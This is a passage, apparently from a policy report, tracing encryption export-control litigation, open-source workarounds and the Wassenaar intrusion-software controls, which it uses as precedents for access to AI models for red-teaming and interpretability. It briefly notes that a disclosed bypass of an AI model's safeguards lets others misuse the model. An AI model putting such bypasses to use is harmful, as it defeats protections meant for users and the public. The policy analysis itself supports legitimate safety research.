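Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes used source code to express ideas, and that Bernstein might well win a claim about his own situation. But he argued that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to keep their messages secret and had no interest in reading the code. He therefore thought that exporting code resembled exporting a device, and that a court should not strike down the whole scheme because of its effect on a few scholars. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but saw merit in Nelson's point and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

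The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* granted a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges and withdrew the opinion, so it was no longer precedent. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) recounts that the rehearing never took place. After the rules changed in January 2000, the court sent the case back to Patel.

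Bernstein argued that the revised rules were still too burdensome. In October 2002 the government told the court it would not enforce several parts of them, according to a press release from Bernstein that McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. In 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. More than eleven years after his first request, Bernstein had no appeals ruling that others could rely on.

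### Junger's classroom

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. In May 1993 he wrote a simple encryption program to show law students what an algorithm was, then realized he might need a license to teach with it. The *Declaration of Peter D. Junger* describes his attempts to find out. A Commerce Department official told him he was now "in the world of bureaucracy, not of common sense". A State Department officer said there were no fixed criteria and gave him the phone number of someone at the NSA, whose name the officer could not reveal. The NSA contact thought discussing the program in class should be fine but called posting it online a "gray area".

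Junger was cautious. He made students certify that they were US citizens or permanent residents, with an exception for some Canadians in 1994. He understood that this requirement had kept a Russian graduate student out of the course in 1995. He did not show the program to colleagues when foreigners were present, and in 1996 he refused his dean's request to send the course materials to a colleague in China. He asked Paul Leyland at Oxford for permission to use a similar program that Leyland had written and posted, but would not send Leyland's own code back to him.

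Junger sued in August 1996. The following summer he asked the Commerce Department to classify his materials, and it ruled that four of his five programs needed an export license. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but an electronic copy would need a license if it contained the controlled code. He did not apply for a license.

Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger on July 2, 1998. Gwin reasoned that encryption source code was "inherently functional" and that people exported it overwhelmingly to transfer that function. Venable (1998), Karn's law firm, pointed out to the judge in Karn's case that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel. Two federal trial courts now disagreed about whether the First Amendment protected encryption source code.

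The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin in April 2000. Martin's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it with a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Martin did not hold that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. He treated the code's function as relevant to how far the government could regulate it, and accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it, and the evidence so far did not settle the matter.

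The court sent the case back to Gwin to consider the revised rules, including whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole. The ACLU, whose Ohio branch represented Junger, celebrated the ruling as a legal first. The ruling was binding only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and it did not decide whether requiring export licenses for code was valid.

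### Teaching, publishing and the missing projects

By 1996 Bernstein was at the University of Illinois at Chicago and planning a cryptography course, and he asked the court to protect him and his students from prosecution. In January 1997 the government agreed to a *Stipulation for Teaching During the Spring 1997 Semester*, which let him lecture to foreign students and give them source code. His class website had to reject visitors from outside the university's network and make each user acknowledge the export rules. In March the two sides amended the agreement to allow access from dormitory computers. The agreement applied to nobody else, so another professor would have had to negotiate separately or risk prosecution.

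The fullest account of a delay comes from Lawrence Miller, a student who took a computer security course at George Washington University in the fall of 1995. About 70% of the roughly 30 students in the class were foreign. Miller's project managed encryption keys for PGP but did not encrypt anything itself. Students had to put their projects on the web and review one another's work. In the *Declaration of Lawrence Miller*, he says he feared that meeting either requirement might break the law. His professor, Lance Hoffman, did not want to exclude foreign reviewers, because the university might regard that as discrimination.

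They wrote to the State Department on November 16. When the draft was due on December 7, Miller handed it in on a floppy disk in a sealed envelope marked with a legal warning. The reply arrived about a week later, too late for the review, and Miller took an incomplete grade. Two students reviewed the project in May 1996. Both were US citizens from Hoffman's public policy class, and one had never taken the security course. Miller thought his own classmates would have given him better technical comments.

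The State Department's reply had said that he needed no license as long as no controlled cryptographic software left the United States. Read naturally, this allowed foreign classmates to review the project in Washington. Miller and Hoffman still restricted the review to citizens, because the letter did not say which parts of the project counted as cryptographic software and an advisory opinion did not bind the department. Their restriction probably went beyond what the department intended to require, which would make it a chilling effect in the strict sense. Junger's restriction may have been a chilling effect too, though he never had such a letter and the ITAR did treat showing technical data to a foreigner as an export.

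These statements are sworn and specific, but Bernstein's lawyers chose them to win a case. The docket lists fifteen declarations they filed on one day in July 1996. Fletcher concluded that the rules had "effectively chilled" Bernstein and other scientists. As evidence of self-censorship, she cited a National Research Council report on companies that kept quiet about their complaints because they depended on the licensing officials. That is a real harm, but it concerns criticism of the licensing system more than research. In the same opinion, she called cryptography a "flourishing science".

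The lawsuits also relied on an unusual group of people. Bernstein, Junger and Miller had all written their programs before they ran into legal obstacles, and all were stubborn enough to question officials and then describe the experience under oath. Someone who avoided cryptography from the start would have had no program to classify and little reason to come forward. Miller worried that his professors would be less willing to approve such projects in future because his had taken so much of their time. He wrote his declaration while still revising the project, too early to know whether they were.

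## Open-source encryption under export control and the exemption of 2000

Karn, Bernstein and Junger each wanted to know whether they could publish finished code. Open-source projects faced a harder problem, because volunteers in many countries write the software together and anyone may copy and change the source code. Before 2000, an American who sent encryption code to colleagues abroad generally needed a license.

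Moving the server to another country did not solve this. In July 1999 supporters of NetBSD, a free operating system, were discussing a Canadian site for a version with strong encryption. Bertrand (1999), in *Free Canadian hosting of NetBSD International with strong crypto*, pointed out that American code could go to Canada without a license only if nobody re-exported it. A project that wanted to supply the whole world needed encryption code from outside the United States. Just as Junger had kept foreigners out of his classroom, some open-source projects kept Americans from working on their code.

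### Writing encryption without Americans

OpenBSD, another free operating system, was run from Calgary. According to the project, Canada placed no significant restriction on exporting cryptographic software, so it built encryption into many parts of the system. It accepted cryptographic code only from countries with suitable export rules. *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999) included a disclaimer that all the cryptographic work was done outside countries with restrictive laws. People therefore could not work on the encryption from within the United States, though the disclaimer did not cover the rest of the system.

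John Gilmore, an American entrepreneur, founded FreeS/WAN to make encryption the norm for internet traffic, using the IPsec standards. The project went further in avoiding US controls. According to Packt's *the history of openswan*, Gilmore barred all Americans from coding for it, ran it from Canada and Europe, and never accepted an American patch. He feared that a single American contribution would give the US government a say in who could use the software. FreeS/WAN still released version 1.0 in April 1999. Companies had similar worries. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, reports that a large bank's representative said one US citizen working on its encryption software in England might "taint" it.

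SSLeay was developed outside the United States from the start because its author, Eric Young, lived in Australia. In April 1995 Young was looking for what he called "a mindless programming project", and his friend Tim Hudson suggested SSL, the protocol that protects web connections. Young had already written a library for DES, then the US government's standard cipher, and he could write much of the rest from public specifications. By December, when he described the work in *SSLeay* (1995), he had a free library that duplicated work American companies had done but could not freely export.

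American companies then used SSLeay. Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach*, quoting *Wired*, names Stronghold, a web server from the Californian company C2Net, among the products built on it. It also reports that RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened a Brisbane office to get around the export limits and hire Young and Hudson.

Netscape supplied the best-known test of how quickly foreigners could replace missing code. In 1998 it published the source code of its web browser as Mozilla, but export law forced it to remove the encryption first. Tech Monitor reported that a group of ten researchers and developers, including Young and Hudson, planned to restore full-strength encryption using SSLeay. LWN, a Linux news site, reported in April that they were working in Australia without American technical support. By late June a full-strength version called Cryptozilla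 existed. The project still faced government opposition outside the United States. *AU Cryptozilla Attack* (Young, 1998), a notice from the archivist John Young, pointed readers to an article about Australian official action against it.

Mozilla's own developers waited much longer. In January 2000, as the rules changed, Internet News' *mozilla.org Adds Security to Open Source Initiative* reported that Sun and Netscape would contribute their security code, starting by March 31. That code still lacked the central encryption routines, which a Mozilla FAQ quoted on Slashdot (2000) attributed to RSA's patent and to code licensed from RSA. That July, Mozilla (2000) planned to add the RSA algorithm after September 20, when the patent was due to expire. Export controls therefore explain most of the nearly two-year delay before January 2000, but not the months of delay that followed.

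Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, divided its software between two archives. The Debian Wiki's *The non-US archive* explains that packages containing encryption went to a separate server in the Netherlands. Debian had to run and document this second archive, and users had to add it to their settings. The Dutch archive also held software with patented algorithms, for reasons unrelated to export law, and an early proposal to merge the two archives, *Allowing crypto in the main archive*, would have left that software there.

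All these projects produced working encryption, so the rules did not stop the technology, but they did exclude some contributors and make others repeat existing work. The project histories do not show how many patches Americans would have contributed without the rules.

### What the controls delayed

Officials had not expected to stop encryption everywhere. The National Research Council's committee, which spoke to senior officials, concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to show products to officials before exporting them. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to some communications, but they still valued a delay of several years.

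By that standard the controls had some success. The committee found that they had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". Most people and companies would use encryption only if it came inside software they already wanted, and American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. The Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Major powers could design their own ciphers, so the controls worked mainly against governments, companies and individuals that depended on commercial products. The committee also noted that few people used encryption even inside the United States, so lack of interest was probably part of the reason it spread slowly.

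The controls also weakened the software that Americans used. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market programs whose encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Netscape used 40-bit keys in its downloadable browser and sold the stronger version only in boxed copies in the United States and Canada. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which domestic users could replace if they knew to do so.

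This was partly deliberate. No law limited encryption inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export rules to influence domestic products, because companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. The FBI told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products sold in the country. The controls could slow mass use without stopping determined users. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997), for example, describes a free program that upgraded an exported browser to the strength of the American one.

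Some software lost features that the rules treated leniently. Kerberos, which checks the identity of people logging in to a network, could also encrypt their messages. Most sites that distributed its source code removed all the cryptography, including what the identity checks needed. As far as the committee knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on a version that only checked identity, so it was unclear whether the rules would have allowed one. One company also removed all the cryptography from a product because it expected trouble over exports. Both cases are good examples of a chilling effect. The committee also thought small companies were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether, because they lacked the lawyers and contacts to deal with the licensing system.

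### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls pointed to the number of foreign products. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council's committee looked at sales brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found poor handling of keys. A British program, for example, accepted a key one character long. The committee did not think American stand-alone products were better on average.

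Lance Hoffman, the professor who had helped Miller seek advice on his student project, led an update of the TIS survey at George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999). His team found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used one of five stronger alternatives to DES. The team posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, consulted trade publications, and found most of the new entries through web searches. It also drew on products that the earlier survey team had bought or downloaded. It judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

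Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study, which is a reason to treat its conclusions with care, though others could check the product list. A larger problem is that the count measures how many products were available and is weak evidence of how many people used them. The increase of 149 may also reflect better searching. For example, Mexico went from one product to six because the team discovered a single company's range. The team did not systematically update the American list, so the survey cannot show that foreign companies were gaining market share.

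The evidence about particular companies is more persuasive. Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A 1998 report by a Commerce Department advisory committee, reproduced by Hoffman and colleagues, credited Brokat with half of the European market. Several foreign companies advertised that they were free of American export rules. The survey also found that PGP, RSA and Sun had acquired foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser controls.

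The two studies conflict less than the political argument suggests. By 1996 a foreign buyer could find strong encryption, but it usually did not come with popular software. By 1999 that gap was smaller, and the commercial cost of the controls was easier to see. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* later said the 1999 project "arguably" led to changes in the rules. Lawsuits and industry lobbying were under way at the same time, so the project's contribution is hard to establish.

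### From a license to an email

The January 2000 rule allowed most open-source encryption to be exported without prior permission. In *current IPSEC/SKIP implementations?*, Gilmore (2000) replied to a developer who had summarized the rule as letting authors export "unencumbered" source code by notifying the government. Mozilla directed its contributors to one provision for source code and another for compiled programs.

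An author had to make the source code publicly available and notify the Commerce Department by the time of export. The notice could give the code's web address or include a copy. A later version of the rule required authors to send the notice to the NSA as well. Authors did not have to wait for a reply, but they could not knowingly send the code to an embargoed country.

Debian's archive held thousands of packages and had copies on servers around the world, so even a simple notice raised legal questions. Hartman explained in *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive* that Debian had no legal organization of its own. A nonprofit held its money, and a volunteer's mistake might put those assets at risk. After taking legal advice, Debian decided to send a notice covering its main archive and all the copies, and to update it as developers added software. *Crypto software to be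 included into main Debian distribution* told the operators of copies that they need not send their own notices, but suggested they consider blocking downloads from embargoed countries as a sign of good faith.

By 2021, BIS no longer applied the EAR at all to publicly available encryption source code, or to programs compiled from it, once the code's author had met the notice requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), effective March 29 of that year, then removed the notice requirement for code using standard cryptography. BIS expected this to cut the number of notices by 80%.

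Authors must still notify BIS and the NSA about "non-standard cryptography". *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes this as proprietary or unpublished cryptography, including methods neither approved by a recognized standards body nor otherwise published. A cryptographer who publishes a new cipher in a paper before posting the code therefore does not seem to have to give notice. *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, gives open-source code that calls a proprietary encryption tool as an example of code that still requires notice.

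A company selling a proprietary encryption library must usually submit it to BIS for classification and wait 30 days before exporting it under the standard exception. An open-source library with the same standard ciphers needs neither this review nor a notification email. BIS also kept the review for proprietary products that use non-standard cryptography.

### How far the exemption ended the effect

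The exemption solved most of the legal problem for open-source authors in January 2000, but projects adapted at different speeds. Mozilla announced its security code within days. Debian waited two years. In early 2002, LWN published Debian's announcement that OpenSSL (the successor to SSLeay) and two other encryption packages had entered the main archive. The Dutch archive became obsolete only with the "sarge" release in 2005. Before the merger, Hartman (2002) wrote in *WARNING* that he maintained two American-written packages in the Dutch archive, one of them Kerberos. So Americans were already taking part while Debian still had the burden of keeping the archives separate.

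FreeS/WAN did not reopen to American contributors after the exemption. In 2000 Henry Spencer, one of its developers, warned that Congress had recently tightened the rules on satellite technology after years of reasonable treatment. If the project accepted American code and the encryption rules changed back, he argued, it would be extremely difficult to prove that every American contribution had been removed. In a December 2001 message quoted in *FreeSWAN & US export controls* (Reinhold, 2001), Gilmore wrote that no binding precedent prevented the government from reversing the exemption. Another participant, Jim Choate, replied that courts had since recognized source code as protected speech. Both had a point, since the Sixth Circuit had protected code in principle without striking down the licensing rules.

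A critic in the *FreeSWAN & US export controls* discussion thought the policy served the government's aims. By refusing Americans, the critic argued, FreeS/WAN kept its code out of the main Linux kernel, where it would have had more users and testers, and companies with lawyers to defend it. The reversal that Spencer feared has not happened. The project's caution was understandable in 2000, but after that the law no longer required it to exclude Americans, and the harm from continuing to do so came from distrust.

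The encryption projects could respond this way because encryption software was easy to rewrite. Young began SSLeay as a spare-time project, and ten people set out to restore encryption to Mozilla. They worked from published methods on ordinary computers, and a correct implementation of DES written in Brisbane could exchange messages with one written in California. Nobody can rebuild a frontier AI model that way, because training one takes enormous computing power, data and a large specialist staff, and a second model trained from scratch would not behave exactly like the first. An evaluator testing a particular model's safeguards therefore needs that model. Researchers can develop some interpretability methods on open-weight models instead, but they cannot assume that findings about one model's internal workings will hold for another.

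The same difference strengthens the government's case. Export controls on encryption had limited effect on anyone who could write or download a replacement, but controls on a closed model's weights can keep them from people who have no practical way to make their own. Outside researchers who lose access to the model also have no practical way to replace it.

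## Controls on intrusion software and security researchers, 2013 to 2022

In 2013 governments agreed to control the tools that intruders use to break into computers, and the dispute that followed is the closest precedent for red-teaming AI models. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use to take over a computer or read its data. They often prove that a flaw matters by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Similarly, the developer of an AI model needs to see a safeguard bypass to fix the flaw, but anyone else who sees it can misuse the model.

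The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (41 in 2015) that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Members agree on changes at a meeting each December and then write them into their own export laws. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) emphasizes how much discretion this leaves each country. No member can veto another's sales, and in 2019 China and Israel were still not members.

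France and Britain proposed the 2013 controls because Western companies were selling surveillance technology to repressive governments. One such company had sold Bahrain FinFisher, a program that could secretly monitor a person's computer. The members also added controls on systems for monitoring internet traffic across whole networks, but the entries on "intrusion software" caused most of the trouble for researchers.

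### What the 2013 text covered

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) quotes a definition of intrusion software with two conditions. The software had to be designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that the program ran instructions from outside. Spyware and most exploits do this.

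The members controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Bratus and colleagues thought the members had chosen this approach so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

A sample is much more useful with an explanation of how it works, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Researchers who report a vulnerability often explain to the software company how an attack gets past its defenses. Incident responders may need to send similar information to colleagues abroad. The text could therefore require a license for ordinary defensive work, even though the exploit itself was not on the list.

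Bratus and colleagues also pointed out that much legitimate software alters how other programs run. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, altered programs to help developers monitor, debug and patch them. Researchers were also building tools that generated exploits automatically, to identify which flaws most urgently needed fixing. The definition excluded debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but Bratus and colleagues argued that a short list of exceptions could not cover all the techniques that defenders used.

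The controls did not cover published material, including exploits posted for anyone to download. But researchers who discover a flaw usually warn the software company privately, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Sending that warning abroad with the exploit included could require a license.

### The American proposal of 2015

The European Union put the controls into effect about a year after the 2013 agreement, but the United States asked for comments first. On May 20, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* proposed requiring a license for exports to every destination except Canada. The proposal covered products for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

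BIS planned to review some applications favorably, including those for American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and for commercial partners in closely allied countries. But by default, it would deny applications for anything that supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Many researchers look for and report zero-day flaws. An applicant might also have to give BIS the relevant source code.

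BIS said it did not know what impact the rule would have. It expected to issue broad licenses. It asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research and how many license applications they would need to make, including for deemed exports to foreign employees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2015 proposed rule received almost 300 comments. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarized three main objections: the entries covered more than the government intended, licensing would burden legitimate work, and the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, noted that the company had paid more than $4 million to researchers around the world for finding and fixing flaws. A license requirement would have directly affected exchanges between these researchers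 and Google's engineers, who were often in different countries.

Threatpost, a security news site, reported that BIS dropped the draft in July, after the 60-day comment period. Researchers expected a second draft, but the government decided that rewording the American rule would not be enough. It went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to change the text they had all agreed on.

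### The case for controlling spyware

The most persuasive defense of the controls came from groups that shared many of the researchers' concerns. Anderson (2015) wrote *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* jointly with Human Rights Watch, EFF and three other organizations. EFF had backed Bernstein's lawsuit against the encryption rules, so it knew the harm export controls could do to research.

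The groups described records found after the Arab revolutions of 2011 showing that Western companies had supplied surveillance and censorship technology to the fallen governments. Newly leaked documents from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, listed customers in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and elsewhere. These governments could use spyware against journalists and activists. Victims and human rights groups had tried suing the suppliers, with uncertain results. A license requirement would let officials examine the customer before a sale and punish a company that sold without permission.

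The groups replied to the researchers that BIS could narrow the rule without giving up on this purpose. They asked it to exempt widely available security software, issue broad licenses for penetration-testing tools sold to private users, and control exploit-development technology only when it went to governments or was for military or police use. They also asked BIS to review the rule regularly and correct any mistakes. They recognized that export controls could not end the spyware trade, especially when sellers operated outside Wassenaar countries.

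Bratus and colleagues also supported the aim but wanted a different definition. They argued that surveillance depends on secretly sending data out of a device, so governments should control software that does this without informed permission from the user or whoever created the data. This definition would have excluded most research tools. It would probably also have excluded an exploit sold to a spyware company, because the exploit might only give access to another program that sent the data. The groups' focus on the customer seems better suited to exploit sales, although it requires exporters to find out whom they are really dealing with.

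The British government cited human rights and national security. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, the government said in its guidance that it did not intend to inhibit security research or information sharing. Unlike the American proposal, the guidance exempted mass-market software. But a researcher could still need a license for the kind of sharing that the government said it wanted to protect.

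### HP and the Tokyo hacking contest

The clearest interruption came at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money by breaking into fully updated phones, computers or browsers. HP's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately reported them to the makers of the affected products.

Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* reports that early in 2015 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) warned Pwn2Own contestants in Vancouver that "Exploits are export controlled items" and advised them to consult lawyers. The warning was broader than the Wassenaar text, which did not list exploits themselves, though the explanations submitted with them might have needed a license. HP still sponsored that contest.

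HP then withdrew from the mobile contest planned for Tokyo in November. Jewel Timpe, an HP research manager, told Threatpost that HP saw no easy way to get licenses fast enough to move each finding from the researcher to ZDI and on to the manufacturer. HP likewise blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. HP found Canada's version of the rules much clearer than Japan's.

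HP reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but Dragos Ruiu, who organized the conference that hosted the contest, insisted it was accurate. Ruiu (2015) wrote in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* on September 2 that the withdrawal was the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. He planned to hold the contest without HP and have contestants give their findings to the manufacturers' representatives in Japan, so that nothing had to go to the United States first.

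ZDI returned to Tokyo a year later. *Presenting Mobile Pwn2Own 2016*, a forum post by QuoVadis (2016), reproduces an organizers' announcement that ZDI was returning "After taking a year off to do some paperwork". ZDI, which by then belonged to the security company Trend Micro, paid researchers $215,000 for flaws in an Android phone and an iPhone, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016).

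The export rules therefore led the sponsor to withdraw from the contest for one year. HP said it expected the licensing process to be too slow and uncertain, but never said that Japan had refused it a license. ZDI returned more than a year before the Wassenaar members agreed on exemptions, so the international text had not made the contest impossible. Either a large company with good lawyers needed a year to find a way to comply, or ZDI's new owner was more willing to take the risk. A smaller sponsor with less legal help might not have returned.

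### The missing pages in a student's dissertation

For his dissertation in ethical hacking at Northumbria University in England, Grant Willcox tested EMET, a free Microsoft program that made other software harder to attack. He modified three publicly available exploits to get past EMET's protections. Threatpost reported that one bypassed every protection on a fully updated Windows computer and the other two bypassed most. When he published the 131-page dissertation in the summer of 2015, he left out several pages describing the exploits.

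Willcox said he withheld exploit details partly because of the Wassenaar Arrangement. He worried about a sentence in its definition of intrusion software, but the definition alone did not require a license for anything. His explanation of the exploits might have counted as controlled technology, but nobody gave him a ruling. iTnews' *Researcher withholds exploit details over export control concerns* reported that he studied the rules himself and that neither he nor the university consulted a lawyer. When he asked the British customs authority, it referred him to another department.

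The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) describes a separate objection from Willcox's university, whose ethics review rejected public release because someone might use the exploits to attack a company. Willcox told Threatpost that he had considered making the code public, which would not have broken the export rules, but the ethics board prohibited it and he could have lost his degree.

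The export rules discouraged a more careful way of sharing the work, which was to show the exploits privately to EMET experts in other countries. Willcox thought their feedback would have helped him understand the program better, but he decided against it because he feared he would need a license. He offered the code to British security consultancies if they could show that they would use it only for protection. This was a chilling effect, since he chose not to share the exploits abroad because he was unsure what the law required, but it accounts for only part of what was missing from the dissertation. He accepted that the university might have made the same decision even with clearer guidance.

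### Licensing delays and predictions

British officials aimed to decide most license applications within 20 days and 99% within 60. Tom Cross, chief technology officer of the security company Drawbridge Networks, told iTnews that this was much too slow when new zero-day flaws appeared every week. He also thought the British guidance would slow the exchange of malicious code samples between antivirus companies. The official figures were targets and Cross was predicting, so neither shows how long any researcher waited.

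Cross made a stronger point about what the British controls covered. The government suggested in its guidance that a description of an attack might escape control if the attack only opened the Windows calculator, a common harmless way to demonstrate an exploit. Cross replied that an exploit that can open the calculator can run other programs too. A researcher who followed the guidance could still be unsure which demonstrations were safe to send abroad.

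The most serious warnings concerned the American proposal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Calls For Urgent Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes Martin and Willis predicting a "significant negative impact on the open security research community". That impact did not occur, but BIS had dropped the proposal, possibly because of such comments, so the prediction was never tested.

Europe provides a partial test, because the broad text applied there for about three years before Wassenaar members agreed on exemptions. Open publication remained outside the controls, although Bratus and colleagues had predicted that the definitions would impose a prior restraint on publishing security research, as the encryption rules had done. Security research clearly continued, and in July 2015 Threatpost called Willcox's dissertation one of the few publicly reported casualties of the arrangement. But this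 is weak evidence about private exchanges, because if a researcher decided not to email an exploit to a colleague in another country, probably nobody else heard about it.

The controls also affected VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits and was closer to their intended target. In November 2014, VUPEN announced that it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which was not a Wassenaar member. Willcox had heard about the move and took it as a sign that the rules were serious. For supporters of the controls, it was at best a partial success, since VUPEN could keep selling exploits from Singapore.

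### The exemptions of 2017

Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first bug bounties, served in the US technical expert group that helped renegotiate the text. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, her Luta Security essay opposing the 2026 order on Anthropic's models, she recalls that the work took years and eventually won exemptions for defensive activity.

The members published their changes in December 2017. Grooten (2017) reported them for a security publication in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. He thought it made sense for the arrangement to cover digital weapons but acknowledged how controversial this was among security professionals. The new text limited the entries on equipment and software to products for generating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software, and excluded products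 that only provided ordinary updates.

The most important change for researchers was an exemption for technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure meant identifying a flaw, reporting it, or analyzing it with people responsible for getting it fixed. Cyber incident response meant exchanging necessary information about an incident with people responsible for dealing with it. A researcher no longer needed a license to explain an exploit privately to a foreign software company.

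The exemption covered technology but not the controlled tools, and it depended on the purpose of the exchange. Two academics comparing methods of attack could not rely on it if they had no plan to help anyone fix a particular flaw. This distinction matters for AI evaluation because some red-teaming leads to a report that a developer can act on, while other studies compare weaknesses across many models.

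### License Exception ACE

The United States put the revised controls into its own law much later, through an interim rule that BIS published in October 2021. The rule included a new exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). BIS delayed the effective date to March 7, 2022, so it could prepare guidance, and issued the final version on May 26.

ACE lets people send controlled cybersecurity tools and technology to most countries without applying for a license. Its restrictions depend on BIS's country groups. Country Group D contains countries that raise various security or weapons concerns, including China, and Group E contains those under the strictest controls. The main provisions in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as of August 2026, are as follows.

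| Recipient or use | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Private company or researcher in most countries | Yes |
| Government body in a country outside Groups D and E | Yes |
| Government body in a Group D country, or anyone acting for it | Generally no |
| Private recipient in China or another country in subgroups D:1 or D:5 | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or for certain recipients such as banks, insurers, hospitals and US subsidiaries |
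| Citizen of one of those countries who is in the United States and not acting for its government | Yes |
| Anyone in a Group E country, or a citizen of one in the United States | No |
| Anyone the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will use the item on a system without its owner's permission | No |

A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can therefore usually work with controlled tools under ACE, as long as the student isn't acting for a government. This is much less restrictive than the rules that led Junger to exclude foreign students from his course. A British government laboratory also qualifies because Britain is not in Group D, but a government-run research institute in China does not. A few narrow exceptions let police, courts and national incident-response teams in some Group D countries, such as Israel, receive certain items.

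BIS predicted that the rule would lead to only 170 extra license applications a year and cost exporters $2,520 in paperwork. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule was so complicated, but no one provided a better figure. The estimate covered the time needed to fill in applications, while the commenter was concerned about the work of finding out whether an application was necessary. DLA Piper, a law firm, argued in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the ACE license exception depended so much on the facts of each case that it would be useful for only a narrow range of exports. That seems too pessimistic about research between friendly countries, but a researcher might still need a lawyer to be sure the exception applied.

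BIS received 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The exemptions had probably satisfied many of the critics, though some may have lost interest after six years. In its response in the Federal Register (2022), BIS gave a more detailed definition of a government recipient but kept the restriction on people acting for governments. One commenter had objected that the restriction would chill work with foreign researchers and bug hunters, because exporters would have to check a person's government connections before communicating with them. BIS agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary, but thought that removing the restriction would let Group D governments obtain the tools through intermediaries.

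The Wassenaar members took four years to fix the text they had agreed on in 2013, and the United States took more than eight years to bring the revised controls into force. During that time, Americans avoided the broadest version because their government had asked for comments before adopting it. European researchers had to work under that version during the negotiations, and even after 2017 they depended on their own governments to adopt the exemptions.

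Some commenters in 2021 still wanted the exemptions to cover routine exchanges of exploits for research and prevention. BIS declined to change the rule, saying that much of the information that worried them, such as which products had flaws and how attackers operated, was not controlled. It promised to explain this in guidance. Researchers who wanted to exchange exploit-development methods privately, without working on a particular fix, still had to check whether ACE applied or apply for a license.

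## The 2025 control on model weights and what it meant for interpretability

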